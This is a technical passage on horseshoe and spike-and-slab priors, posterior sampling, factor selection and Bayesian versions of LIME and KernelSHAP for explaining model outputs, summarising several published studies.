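Yes-or-no data can also leave the largest effects almost unconstrained. Suppose a single factor perfectly separates the runs, so that the model refuses whenever the factor is above some value and complies whenever it is below. A larger effect always makes these outcomes more probable, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. A similar problem arises if a behaviour never occurs in the runs that contain a certain factor, which is quite likely when the behaviour is rare.

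When a factor separates the data on its own, the likelihood is nearly flat for large effects, so the posterior has the same kind of tail as the prior. The horseshoe's tail falls off as 1/β². The posterior mean is the integral of β times the density, and this product falls off only as 1/β, so the integral is infinite and the mean doesn't exist.

Piironen and Vehtari's regularized horseshoe limits the size of the largest effects by modifying the local scales:

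βⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²λ̃ⱼ²)

λ̃ⱼ² = c²λⱼ² / (c² + τ²λⱼ²)

The constant c is the width of the slab, as in the spike-and-slab prior. When τλⱼ is much smaller than c, λ̃ⱼ is almost equal to λⱼ and the prior behaves like the original horseshoe. The two priors become identical as c goes to infinity. When τλⱼ is much larger than c, the prior approaches a Gaussian with standard deviation c. For example, with τ = 0.00263 and c = 1, a local scale of 1 gives a prior standard deviation of 0.0026, about the same as under the original horseshoe. A local scale of 10,000 gives 1.0, compared with 26 under the original horseshoe.

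The prior now shrinks every estimate by at least a fraction b = 1/(1 + nc²/σ²), and m_eff falls by roughly the same proportion. When the data are informative, b is very small. For example, it is only 0.25% for 400 runs, a behaviour seen in half of them and c = 2. The formula for τ₀ therefore still works, with p₀ as the guessed number of effects far from zero.

Unless the researcher knows how large the real effects can be, Piironen and Vehtari advise giving c² an inverse-gamma prior, which makes the slab a Student-t distribution. They mostly use four degrees of freedom and a scale of 2. This prior puts little probability on very small values of c, which would shrink effects that the data have shown to be large.

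Piironen and Vehtari tested the idea on 30 simulated yes-or-no observations with 100 factors. Two factors had different averages in the two classes, and one of them separated the classes perfectly. Under the original horseshoe, the plotted posterior samples for that factor's effect ran into the tens of thousands. The Student-t slab kept the samples within a few tens and shrank the 98 irrelevant effects as well as the horseshoe did. A fixed slab with c = 2 kept the samples below about ten, which Piironen and Vehtari considered too restrictive. They had previously proposed thinner tails for the local scales, but these still allowed very large effects and shrank the irrelevant ones much less.

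### How much the guess matters

When the data determine τ well, its prior hardly matters. *Default Bayesian analysis with global-local shrinkage priors* (2015) compared half-Cauchy priors with scales of 0.5, 1 and 5 on a simulated problem with a single large effect and found nearly identical posteriors for the sum of the squared effects. But all three priors are vague, so the comparison doesn't show whether a much smaller scale would have helped.

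Piironen and Vehtari's toy experiment simulated 100 data sets, each with one noisy measurement of each of 400 effects. Twenty effects shared a nonzero value, from 1 to 10 standard errors, and the rest were zero. The experiment compared three choices for τ: a half-Cauchy prior with scale 1, a half-Cauchy prior with the small scale τ₀, and a fixed value of τ₀. In calculating τ₀, p₀ was set to the true number of nonzero effects, 20. For effects well above the detection threshold, fixing τ gave clearly the smallest error, and the half-Cauchy with scale τ₀ came second. When the nonzero effects equalled 4 standard errors, fixing τ gave the largest error of the three, even though p₀ was exactly right.

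The earlier horseshoe table shows why, since the ratio of real to null effects is the same as in the invented case. An effect of 4 often produces an estimate of only 3, which the horseshoe with this τ cuts to about 0.8. When τ is small, every effect needs strong evidence to avoid heavy shrinkage. Once τ and the noise level are fixed, each estimate in this problem shrinks independently of the others, so Piironen and Vehtari's description of noise as taking up part of a limited budget for m_eff is somewhat misleading. Setting p₀ slightly above the true number reduced the error in this case. A researcher who would rather keep a few false leads than miss a moderate effect also has reason to guess high.

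On real data, the main problem was a prior that allowed too many active factors. Piironen and Vehtari used logistic regression to classify samples in four cancer data sets, with between 54 and 102 samples and between 1,536 and 7,129 gene measurements. In the ovarian data, which had 54 samples, the half-Cauchy prior with scale 1 left the posterior for τ almost the same as the prior. So many factors remained active that the classes became separable, and some estimated effects were in the hundreds. With p₀ = 3, the same model gave a much smaller m_eff and effects of sensible size. Redundancy among the genes is one likely reason the data provided so little information about τ, as the most prominent gene had a correlation of at least 0.5 with 314 others.

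They then measured predictive accuracy over 50 random splits of each data set into training and test samples. For the original horseshoe, every guess from p₀ = 1 to p₀ = n gave better predictions and faster computation than a half-Cauchy scale of 1 in all four data sets. A guess could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more and still be useful. The regularized horseshoe depended less on the guess in the ovarian and colon data but clearly benefited from it in the prostate and leukemia data.

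The slab made little difference to accuracy. Compared with the original horseshoe, the regularized version was significantly better on the colon data, significantly worse on the leukemia data, where the slab was probably too narrow, and about equal on the other two. The slab helped more with computation. Between 1% and 30% of the original horseshoe's sampling steps triggered a warning that the results might be biased, while the regularized version produced very few warnings. Both versions predicted better than the lasso for any reasonable guess of the number of influential factors, though sometimes only slightly. The lasso took less than a second, while the regularized horseshoe took 30 to 60 minutes on the two largest data sets.

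Setting p₀ too low can also hurt predictions. In the 2016 paper, Piironen and Vehtari predicted four properties of corn from 700 measurements on each of 80 samples. For some of these properties, very small values of p₀ gave bad predictions, even with the heavy-tailed half-Cauchy prior. A half-normal prior did worse with low guesses, although on the cancer data it sometimes gave a simpler model with equal or better accuracy when p₀ was well chosen. These data sets all have far more factors than observations. With 400 runs and 100 factors, the data should constrain τ more tightly, so the guess should matter less.

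Another approach is to choose a prior that is less sensitive to a badly chosen global scale than the horseshoe or the lasso. *Log-Scale Shrinkage Priors and Adaptive Bayesian Global-Local Shrinkage Estimation* (2018) proposes one such prior, the log-t, which has an infinite density at zero and tails heavier than a Cauchy distribution's at any scale. But these heavier tails would make the problem with separable data worse unless the researcher added a slab.

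### Letting a language model rank the candidates

A single p₀ treats all factors alike, although a researcher often has some idea which ones are more likely to matter. Scoring thousands of candidates by hand is impractical. Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, give the job to a language model. The model scores each factor's relevance from 1 to 5, and the scores wⱼ set the inclusion probabilities of a spike-and-slab prior:

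θⱼ = s · wⱼ^η / (average of w^η over all factors)

Here s is the overall share of factors expected to matter, and η controls how strongly the scores affect each factor's prior probability. With η = 0, every factor has the same probability s. Suppose the language model gives five of the 100 invented factors a score of 5 and the others a score of 1. With s = 0.05 and η = 2, each high-scoring factor has a prior probability of 57% and each of the others has 2.3%.

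Such a prior matters most for weak effects. In the invented case, a language model score of 5 would raise the inclusion probability for an estimate of 0.1 from 5% to 58%, and almost all the support for that increase would come from the score. The data support an estimate of 0.2 much more strongly, so a score of 1 would lower its inclusion probability only from 95% to 90%.

Skinner and colleagues include several safeguards against bad scores. The data help determine both s and η, and η = 0 has a prior probability of one half, so the model can ignore scores that conflict with the data. They ask for coarse scores because language models estimate exact probabilities poorly. They also require that the language model not see the data, because the analysis would then count the same evidence twice. In a study of prompts, this means giving the language model descriptions of the factors but no transcripts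 or results.

The method was tested on simulated data with 1,000 correlated factors, 20 of which had real effects, and with scores that ranged from random to perfect. With 100 observations, the ordinary spike-and-slab prior had a total absolute error of 29.8. Good but imperfect scores reduced the error to about a quarter of that value, and random scores changed it by less than 0.1. LLM-Lasso, an earlier method that uses such scores to adjust the lasso penalty, was much less robust. With mediocre scores, its error was up to 1.64 times that of the ordinary lasso, and in one such setting it never selected a real factor that had a score of 1.

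The gains on real data were smaller. Skinner and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to score more than 1,000 possible predictors of kidney injury after heart surgery, in five patient groups of 163 to 265 people. The data were unpublished, so GPT-5.2 could not have learned the results in training. The scores reduced the spike-and-slab's prediction error in all five groups, by 5% on average, but in two groups the improvement was smaller than the reported standard error. When GPT-5.2 supplied the inclusion probabilities directly, the error rose in every group. The ordinary horseshoe predicted worse than the ordinary spike-and-slab in four groups and no better in the fifth.

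The scores also changed which factors the method selected. The inclusion probability for blood transfusions during surgery rose from 2.5% to 60%, and Skinner and colleagues cite medical literature linking transfusions to kidney injury. The language model presumably gave transfusions a high score because of the same literature, so the literature doesn't independently confirm the result. Researchers who use such scores should therefore also fit the model without them and treat any factor that appears only with the scores as a hypothesis to test in new runs.

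Skinner and colleagues leave the extension to the horseshoe open, because the horseshoe has no inclusion probabilities to adjust. One possibility, suggested by the formula for m_eff, is to give factor j its own scale of θⱼ/(1 − θⱼ) × σ/√n. Since a factor's expected surviving share is a/(1 + a), this would make factor j's share equal to θⱼ. It is untested whether this would be as robust to bad scores as the spike-and-slab version.

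## Computing the posterior and choosing which factors to report

In the invented case, a computer can find the horseshoe posterior one factor at a time, because the factors are uncorrelated and τ is fixed. In most real experiments, the factors are correlated and τ has its own prior, so each effect's estimate depends on all the others. The researcher then has to sample from the joint posterior of the effects, the local scales, τ and σ.

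### A Gibbs sampler for the horseshoe

A Gibbs sampler updates one group of unknowns at a time, drawing it from its distribution given the current values of the rest. After enough sweeps through all the groups, the draws follow the joint posterior. The method works best when each of these distributions has a standard form, but a local scale with a half-Cauchy prior does not have one. Makalic and Schmidt (2015), in *A simple sampler for the horseshoe estimator*, solved this by adding one auxiliary variable per scale. Let IG(s, b) be the inverse-gamma distribution, whose density at x is proportional to x^(−s−1) · exp(−b/x). If

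λⱼ² ~ IG(1/2, 1/νⱼ) and νⱼ ~ IG(1/2, 1)

then λⱼ follows the half-Cauchy distribution. The global scale gets an auxiliary variable ξ in the same way. Makalic and Schmidt measure τ in units of the noise, so the prior variance of an effect is σ²τ²λⱼ².

Given the effect and νⱼ, the density of λⱼ² is now the product of a normal density and an inverse-gamma density. The powers of λⱼ² combine to (λⱼ²)⁻² and the exponents add, which gives another inverse-gamma distribution. The other scales work similarly. With X as the table of factor settings, y as the outcomes and both centred at zero, one sweep has five steps:

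1. Draw all the effects together from Normal(Q⁻¹Xᵀy, σ²Q⁻¹), where Q is XᵀX with 1/(τ²λⱼ²) added to each diagonal entry.
2. Draw σ² from IG((n + D)/2, b), where b is half the sum of the squared residuals plus half the sum of βⱼ²/(τ²λⱼ²).
3. Draw each λⱼ² from IG(1, 1/νⱼ + βⱼ²/(2τ²σ²)).
4. Draw τ² from IG((D + 1)/2, 1/ξ + Σ βⱼ²/(2σ²λⱼ²)).
5. Draw each νⱼ from IG(1, 1 + 1/λⱼ²) and ξ from IG(1, 1 + 1/τ²).

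These steps use a half-Cauchy prior with scale 1 for τ. To use the recommended scale τ₀ instead, the researcher replaces the first 1 in the second argument of ξ's distribution with σ²/τ₀², which is 144,400 in the invented case.

The horseshoe separates large effects from small ones in step 3. In the invented case, with νⱼ = 1, a current effect of 0.5 gives a median local scale of about 160, so the prior for that effect stays wide in the next sweep. A current effect of 0.0025 gives a median of about 1.4, which keeps the prior narrow. This feedback can also make the sampler slow to move an effect between large and small.

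For a yes-or-no outcome, the sampler also draws a weight ωᵢ for each run from a Pólya-gamma distribution. Given these weights, each outcome acts as a measurement of the log-odds, with value (yᵢ − 1/2)/ωᵢ and normal error of variance 1/ωᵢ. The effects therefore still have a normal distribution, and the updates for the scales keep the same form. The model now needs an explicit intercept, which the prior should not shrink.

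The sampler is fast at the scale of the invented case. With 500 observations and 100 factors, Makalic and Schmidt drew 1,000 samples in 0.65 seconds. With 1,000 of each it took 35 seconds, compared with about 25 minutes for an existing package that used slice sampling, a general method for drawing from non-standard distributions. Their sampler also produced less correlated draws on a data set with ten factors. But *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) warns that the sampler can slow down when κ is near 0, because the data then provide little information about the local scale, and suggests slice sampling for such cases. In that study's runs, fewer than ten sweeps were equivalent to one independent draw, so a few thousand sweeps were enough.

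### When factors far outnumber runs

Step 1 becomes the bottleneck as the number of factors grows. The usual method factorises the D × D matrix Q at a cost proportional to D³, and has to repeat this in every sweep because the scales change. Bhattacharya, Chakraborty and Mallick (2015), in *Fast sampling with Gaussian scale-mixture priors in high-dimensional regression*, replaced this with a calculation that only requires solving n equations. Let V be the diagonal matrix of the current prior variances and I the identity matrix:

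1. Draw trial effects u from Normal(0, V) and noise δ from Normal(0, I).
2. Compute v = Xu/σ + δ.
3. Solve (XVXᵀ/σ² + I)w = y/σ − v for w.
4. Set β = u + VXᵀw/σ.

The method simulates an experiment from the prior, then corrects the trial effects using the difference between the real and simulated outcomes. This gives an exact draw, and the amount of computation is proportional to n²D.

The ratio of the two operation counts is (D/n)², or 625 for 400 runs and 10,000 factors, but the actual speed-up is smaller. With 100 observations, Bhattacharya and colleagues found no clear gain at 500 factors and a speed-up of more than 250 times at 5,000, where the ratio is 2,500. In the invented case there are more runs than factors, so the usual method needs less computation. If there are many runs and many factors, solving n equations is also slow, and *Sketching in Bayesian High Dimensional Regression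 With Big Data* (2021) describes embedding the method in an approximate sampler.

### Funnels and divergent transitions

Many researchers use general-purpose software such as Stan, which samples by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats the current values of the unknowns as the position of a particle and moves it in small steps across a landscape defined by the posterior. The researcher only has to write down the model, and can switch to the regularized horseshoe or a different outcome without deriving anything new.

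The horseshoe posterior is difficult for this method because it is shaped like a funnel. In the invented case, the effect of an inert factor has a posterior standard deviation of 0.049 if the factor's local scale is 100, and 0.0026 if it is 1. As the local scale approaches zero, the funnel narrows without limit. No single step size works well throughout the funnel, because steps small enough for the narrow part take too long to cross the wide part.

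Stan reports a divergent transition when a simulated path strays too far from the exact one. Divergences suggest the sampler is missing part of the posterior, so the results may be biased. In the simulated classification problem with separable data, Piironen and Vehtari got almost 200 divergences among 4,000 draws from the original horseshoe. Adjusting the way Stan chooses its step size often removes the few that remain under the regularized horseshoe. Piironen and Vehtari advise against using a model with many divergences even if it predicts better, because the size of the bias is unknown. A Gibbs sampler can explore the same funnel badly without giving this warning.

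Another diagnostic, R-hat, works for any sampler. It compares the variation between chains started from different points with the variation within each chain, and is close to 1 when the chains agree. Fan, Subedi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Bayesian high-dimensional variable selection and inference with the horseshoe family*, accept values below 1.1. In the ovarian cancer data, the three genes with the largest effects had values of 1.09, 1.20 and 1.05, so two of them would have met this threshold. Piironen and Vehtari still treated all three values as a sign of a problem, because correlated genes had given the posterior several peaks. This hardly affected predictions, but a list of factors is less reliable because it can depend on how long the chains happen to spend at each peak.

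### What variational approximations lose

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior, and the most common family treats the unknowns as independent. This is much faster than sampling, but it usually understates uncertainty. For example, if two effects have a joint normal posterior with a correlation of 0.9, the independent approximation gives each a standard deviation 0.44 times the true one.

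A normal approximation is also a problem for the horseshoe when an effect is near the detection threshold. The posterior is then a mixture of a narrow peak at zero and a wide peak around the estimate, and the approximation can represent only one of them. In the invented case, an estimate of 0.20 has an exact posterior mean of 0.15, with 4% of the posterior probability below zero. If the approximation treats the effect, its local scale and νⱼ as independent, the optimisation has two stable solutions. Starting from the least-squares estimate gives an effect of 0.17 with an interval from 0.08 to 0.26, while starting from a local scale of 1 gives an effect of 0.0006. Whether the factor appears to matter therefore depends on the starting point. Running the optimisation from both starting points would reveal the ambiguity, but sampling is needed to find out how much probability each peak holds.

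### Judging each factor separately

The horseshoe posterior contains no exact zeros, so the researcher still has to choose which factors to report. Carvalho and colleagues proposed reporting a factor if the posterior mean of its shrinkage weight κ is below 0.5, which means its estimate keeps more than half its size on average. Another common rule is to report a factor if its 95% credible interval excludes zero.

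The two rules give different results for an estimate of 0.20 in the invented case. The estimate keeps 74% of its size after shrinkage, but its interval includes zero because 4% of the posterior probability is on the other side of zero. The table shows how often each rule would select each true effect if the researcher repeated the experiment with τ fixed at 0.00263. Both rules almost always select the effects of 0.4 and 0.5.

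| Rule | Smallest estimate selected | Effect of 0.1 | Effect of 0.2 | Effect of 0.3 | Average false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests at the 5% level | 0.098 | 52% | 98% | Almost 100% | 4.75 |
| κ below 0.5 | 0.175 | 7% | 69% | 99% | 0.04 |
| 95% interval excludes zero | 0.21 | 1.5% | 43% | 97% | 0.003 |

Both horseshoe rules produce almost no false positives, but they miss the effect of 0.2 far more often than separate tests do. The interval rule in particular is stricter than most researchers would want when looking for factors to investigate further. An 80% interval would lower its cutoff to about 0.18, close to that of the κ rule. Fan and colleagues describe the cutoff for κ as also a matter of judgement.

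van der Pas, Szabó and van der Vaart (2016), in *Uncertainty quantification for the horseshoe*, proved that the interval rule behaves this way in large sparse problems with uncorrelated estimates. It selects nearly all effects above the detection threshold and misses nearly all the smaller ones, and the share of false discoveries stays close to zero. They proved similar results for the κ rule.

On real data, the selected factors can depend heavily on the exact prior. Fan and colleagues looked for genes whose activity predicted that of a particular gene in 120 rats. They had 300 candidate measurements and selected among them with the interval rule. The horseshoe selected 18 measurements and the horseshoe+ selected 23, but only nine were on both lists. The two models predicted equally well. Fan and colleagues also repeated the analysis on 50 random subsets of 80 rats each. One of the horseshoe's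 18 measurements was selected in 42 subsets and another in only one. A researcher can repeat the selection on random subsets of runs to see which factors are stable.

### Choosing a set that preserves the predictions

Rules that judge factors separately ignore the dependence between them. If two nearly identical factors share an effect, both intervals may include zero even though at least one of the factors matters. Hahn and Carvalho (2014), in *Decoupling shrinkage and selection in Bayesian linear models*, therefore treat selection as a separate step after fitting. The researcher first fits the full model with any prior and then looks for a sparse set of effects γ that gives similar predictions, by minimising

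h × (number of nonzero γⱼ) + (1/n) × ‖Xβ̄ − Xγ‖²

Here β̄ is the posterior mean, ‖·‖² is a sum of squares and h is the penalty for each included factor. The formula follows from averaging the squared prediction error over the posterior and dropping the terms that don't depend on γ. Exact minimisation is impractical beyond about 30 factors, so Hahn and Carvalho replace the count of included factors with a lasso penalty that is weaker for factors with larger posterior means. They fit this lasso to the full model's predictions, not to the original outcomes. Varying h produces a sequence of models of different sizes.

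To choose how many factors to report, they calculate the share of variance that each sparse model explains, with a 90% credible interval. They report the smallest model whose interval contains the full model's average share. In data on US crime rates, with 47 observations and 15 factors, this procedure selected the same seven factors under three priors. Selecting every factor with an inclusion probability above one half instead gave seven or eleven factors, depending on the prior, because several probabilities were close to one half.

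The procedure can drop effects that are clearly real. Suppose every estimate in the invented case equals its true effect. Removing the effects of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 lowers the explained share by about two percentage points, while the 90% interval extends more than four points in each direction. The rule would therefore drop the effect of 0.3, even though its estimate is six standard errors from zero. This makes sense if the goal is a short description that predicts well, but not if it is to find every factor that influences the model.

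Projection predictive selection also starts from a full model, called the reference model. Piironen, Paasiniemi and Vehtari (2018), in *Projective Inference in High-dimensional Problems*, look for the smallest set of factors that reproduces its predictions. For a linear model with normal noise, each posterior draw of β and σ² has a simple projection onto a smaller set S:

β_S = (X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹X_SᵀXβ

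σ_S² = σ² + ‖Xβ − X_Sβ_S‖²/n

X_S contains only the columns of X for the factors in S. The projection uses these factors to reproduce as much of the dropped factors' contribution as possible and treats the rest as noise. Because every draw is projected this way, the smaller model keeps the full model's uncertainty, whereas Hahn and Carvalho's method sparsifies only the posterior mean. For a yes-or-no outcome, the projection matches the full model's predicted probabilities.

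A typical search adds factors one at a time, choosing the one that brings the predictions closest to those of the reference model. Piironen and colleagues use a fast form of leave-one-out cross-validation to evaluate the search and choose the number of factors. Cross-validation matters because a search through many candidates can favour factors that fit the observed data by chance. The resulting set is only as good as the reference model. As with the lasso, it can leave out an influential factor that is correlated with another.

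### How often the intervals contain the true effect

A 95% credible interval's coverage, the percentage of experiments in which it contains the true effect, isn't necessarily 95%. For the horseshoe, van der Pas and colleagues proved that coverage depends on the size of the effect. If the global scale is *a* standard errors, coverage is poor for effects between roughly *a* and √(2 ln(1/*a*)) standard errors. As the problem grows and *a* goes to zero, the intervals miss every effect well inside this range, even if the researcher widens them all by a constant factor. With enough widening, they cover nearly all the effects outside the range. In the invented case, the range runs from about 0.003 to 0.12, which includes the effect of 0.1.

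The change is more gradual in an experiment of this size. With τ fixed at 0.00263, the interval covers the effect of 0.1 in about 43% of experiments and the effect of 0.2 in about 80%. Coverage is above 90% for the three larger effects and almost 100% for the inert factors. Even when the estimate is exactly 0.1, the interval ends below 0.1, because the prior pulls nearly all the probability towards zero. Average coverage over all 100 factors is still 99%, so a high average can hide poor coverage of the moderate effects.

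van der Pas and colleagues illustrate the problem with 200 simulated effects, of which five equalled 7 standard errors, five equalled 1.5 and the rest were zero. The intervals covered all the large and zero effects but only two of the five moderate ones. In larger simulations, the method of setting τ also mattered. Estimating it by counting the observations above a threshold gave τ values that were too low and intervals that were too short, and these had the worst coverage of real effects.

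This is partly unavoidable. A confidence region for all the effects together cannot be valid for every possible set of effects and also be as small as possible when only a few effects are nonzero. The ordinary least-squares interval, which is the estimate ± 0.098 in the invented case, covers each effect 95% of the time whatever its size, but it is no narrower when most effects are zero. A researcher who cares about a particular moderate effect can report this interval next to the horseshoe's.

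Coverage is much better for large effects. In simulations with 500 or 1,000 factors, five of which had real effects, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that horseshoe intervals covered those effects 93–95% of the time, compared with 73–85% for two non-Bayesian methods designed to give valid intervals. The horseshoe's intervals for inert factors were also at least 14 times shorter than those of the other methods.

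Earlier work had suggested that valid intervals in such problems require a prior that can set effects to exactly zero, such as the spike-and-slab. Fan and colleagues tested whether the horseshoe, which can't do this, could still give valid intervals. They simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 100 observations and 500 correlated factors, three of which had effects of 1, 1.5 and 2. With normal noise, the horseshoe and horseshoe+ intervals covered these effects 93–94% of the time.

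With heavy-tailed noise, which produces occasional extreme outcomes, coverage under the usual normal model fell to 77–90%. Switching to a Laplace noise distribution, which gives outliers less influence, restored it to 93–97%. The shape of the noise therefore mattered more than the lack of exact zeros. The regularized horseshoe covered the largest effect only 81–85% of the time in the Laplace version. Fan and colleagues attribute this to its similarity to a method that combines lasso and ridge penalties, but an overly narrow slab might also explain it.

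These results show that exact zeros aren't necessary for valid intervals when the effects are strong, but they provide little evidence about weaker effects. The smallest effect was 1, and its average interval was about 0.5 wide under normal noise, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.13. It was therefore nearly eight standard errors from zero, more than twice the detection threshold for 500 candidates.

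## Attributing one output to inputs, context and training examples

In the experiments so far, the researcher looked for factors that matter across many outcomes. She may instead want to explain a single output, such as the label "bulldog" that a classifier gave one photograph, or one sentence that a language model wrote. The same regression works if she creates the runs herself. She removes a random subset of the input's parts, records how the output changes, and repeats this n times. Each part is a candidate factor that equals 1 in runs that keep it and 0 in runs that remove it. She then fits a linear surrogate, whose effects are the attribution scores.

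Because the researcher chooses which parts to remove, she can avoid most of the correlation between factors. If she keeps each part with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the factors are uncorrelated except by chance. Each factor has variance 1/4, so with many more runs than parts, the standard error of an effect is about 2σ/√n, where n is the number of runs and σ is the residual standard deviation.

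Many of these methods record a probability that the model computes exactly, so removing the same parts again gives the same number. The noise σ then describes the error from using the surrogate's weighted sum to approximate the model's response to removals. Over random subsets, this error behaves much like noise, and more runs average it out of the estimated effects.

### LIME and KernelSHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin made this approach popular in 2016 with LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. For a photograph, the parts are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and LIME removes a patch by setting all its pixels to one fixed value. For text, the parts are words. LIME tries to describe the model's behaviour near the original input, so runs that remove more of the input get less weight. Let Z be the table of zeros and ones, y the outputs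 and W the diagonal matrix of weights. The estimate is a weighted ridge regression with penalty λ:

β̂ = (ZᵀWZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀWy

To keep the explanation short, LIME can first select a few parts, for example with the lasso, and fit the regression to those alone.

LIME's weights depend on an arbitrary choice of how quickly they fall with distance. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, derives them from game theory instead. Its target is the Shapley value of each part. To compute this value, imagine adding the parts one at a time in a random order and noting how much the output changes when a given part arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. A linear regression over all the subsets returns exactly these values if a run that keeps s of the D parts has weight

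(D − 1) / (C(D, s) · s · (D − s))

where C(D, s) is the number of subsets of size s. The runs with no parts or all parts would have infinite weight, so the surrogate has to match them exactly. With ten parts, a run that keeps one part has a weight of 0.1, and a run that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014. With 100 parts, about a fifth of the total weight falls on subsets that keep or remove exactly one part, and such a run gives little information about the other 99.

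### Bayesian versions of LIME

LIME chooses at random which parts of the input to remove, so two explanations of the same output can differ. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) used LIME three times to explain a model's output for one photograph of a Bernese mountain dog. Each explanation used 100 runs of the model, and the three sets of important patches were noticeably different. More runs reduce the disagreement but make each explanation slower, because running the model takes up most of the computing time.

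BayLIME gives the effects a Gaussian prior with mean μ₀. Let r be the noise variance divided by the prior variance. For a single factor of variance 1 and n runs of equal weight w, the posterior mean is

(rμ₀ + wnβ̂) / (r + wn)

where β̂ is the least-squares estimate. Zhao and colleagues repeated each explanation 200 times and measured how well the rankings agreed. With μ₀ set to zero and r fitted to the data, BayLIME's explanations were no more consistent than LIME's. Consistency improved only when μ₀ contained outside information, which in this test came from explanations of similar inputs.

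This improvement is partly automatic, because every repeat uses the same prior mean. In some of the tests r was 200, so with 100 runs of weight 1 the prior mean would supply two-thirds of the estimate. The explanations would therefore agree more even if that mean were wrong. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad".

A test with known answers gives better evidence of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues used two image classifiers with backdoors, where a small trigger pattern in the image forces a wrong label. A good explanation of that label should highlight the trigger. They took the prior mean from a separate tool that guesses where the trigger is, and scored each explanation by its overlap with the true location, from 0 to 1. Averaged over 500 images, the overlap rose from 0.385 with LIME to 0.406 with BayLIME for one classifier,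 and from 0.599 to 0.637 for the other. The outside information gave small gains, even for the first classifier, where the tool's guesses had an average overlap of zero. This may be because those guesses could still lie very close to the trigger.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, focused more on the uncertainty of the scores. Their BayesLIME and BayesSHAP give each effect a Gaussian prior with mean zero and the same standard deviation as the noise, and give the noise variance a very vague inverse-chi-squared prior. The posterior mean is then the usual LIME or KernelSHAP estimate, and the posterior also provides a credible interval. In the earlier ridge formula, this prior corresponds to τ = σ. With 100 runs of weight 1, it shrinks every estimate by about 4%, whether large or small, so it does not produce sparsity. To get a short explanation, Slack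 and colleagues suggest selecting the top K parts beforehand, as LIME does. The intervals then do not include uncertainty about which parts belong in the top K.

The intervals help a researcher decide how many runs she needs. If each part stays with probability 1/2, the variance of an effect is about 4σ²/(w̄n), where w̄ is the average weight of a run. For a 95% interval that extends a distance h on either side of the estimate, she needs

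n ≈ 4σ² · (1.96/h)² / w̄

With σ = 0.2 and weights of 1, an interval of ±0.05 takes about 250 runs and an interval of ±0.025 takes about 1,000. The number of runs needed varies widely between inputs because it depends on σ, which measures how badly the surrogate fits. For images of the digit 4, Slack and colleagues estimated that the narrower intervals would need from 200 to 20,000 more runs after an initial 200.

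They also reported that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were 53% more stable on average than the originals when the input changed slightly. This is probably because the Bayesian versions chose their runs differently. The prior can't explain it, because the posterior mean is the same as LIME's for the same runs. After a small initial sample, the Bayesian versions favoured removals whose outcome the surrogate was least able to predict. On photographs of French bulldogs, this method settled within a couple of hundred runs, while random removals took more than 1,000.

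### Conflicting results on coverage

Slack and colleagues checked how often the 95% intervals from 100 runs contained the estimates from 10,000 runs. Coverage ranged from 91% to 97% for BayesLIME and from 88% to 98% for BayesSHAP. *EBLIME* (Zhong, Bhattacharya and Bukkapatnam, 2023) repeated the check for BayesLIME and found much lower coverage, which usually fell further with more runs. The table shows five of the data sets. COMPAS contains criminal records and German Credit contains loan applications.

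| Data set | BayesLIME, 100 runs (Slack and colleagues) | BayesLIME, 100 runs (Zhong and colleagues) | BayesLIME, 400 runs (Zhong and colleagues) | EBLIME, 400 runs (Zhong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French bulldog | 94.8% | 84.1% | 43.5% | 97.4% |
| Broccoli | 91.4% | 81.0% | 47.1% | 100% |
| Digit 4 | 97.2% | 93.2% | 87.9% | 96.2% |
| COMPAS | 95.5% | 45.7% | 9.8% | 95.7% |
| German Credit | 96.9% | 90.5% | 91.5% | 98.1% |

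Coverage falls with more runs if the intervals narrow around a value other than the reference. Zhong and colleagues attribute the decline to BayesLIME's assumption that the effects and the noise have the same scale, but that assumption matters less as the number of runs grows. If BayesLIME and LIME use the same weights and the same parts, their estimates should converge. The decline is therefore more likely to come from different settings for the intervals and the reference estimates than from the prior.

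EBLIME replaces the fixed scale with one that the data help determine. Each effect has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation σt, where t is shared by all the effects and has a half-Cauchy prior with scale 1. This is the horseshoe prior with every local scale fixed at 1, so EBLIME is a ridge regression whose penalty is estimated from the data. Its intervals covered the reference value 95–100% of the time on every data set, which suggests that many were wider than necessary.

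Zhong and colleagues also tested whether better intervals lead to better explanations, using ultrasound images of 3D-printed parts with defects in known positions. EBLIME's five highest-scoring patches covered the defect in 50 of 69 images, compared with 48 for both LIME and BayesLIME. This difference is too small to show an advantage.

Even perfect coverage in these tests would not show that the scores identify the true cause of an output, because the reference value is only the best linear approximation to the model near one input. The intervals describe how much the scores would change with different random removals, so they can be very narrow even when the surrogate fits badly. An adversary can also manipulate the scores by training a model to recognise the altered inputs and behave harmlessly on them. Slack and colleagues expect their Bayesian versions of LIME and KernelSHAP to be vulnerable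 to such attacks whenever they use the same removals as the originals.

### Explanations with a sparse prior

In *BELIEF*, Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2025) use a prior that favours sparse explanations. They trace much of LIME's inconsistency to scores that change sign between repeats, and penalise these changes with a "sign-entropy" prior. The entropy of a sign is highest when positive and negative values are equally probable, as expected for a part with no effect. BELIEF also drops parts from the surrogate during fitting.

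Bora and colleagues report that BELIEF has significantly better consistency and fidelity (how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour) than LIME and its earlier variants. BELIEF performed about as well as SLICE, a LIME variant from 2024, but ran much faster. The gain in fidelity is more informative than the gain in consistency, which is unsurprising because BELIEF removes the parts whose signs are unstable.

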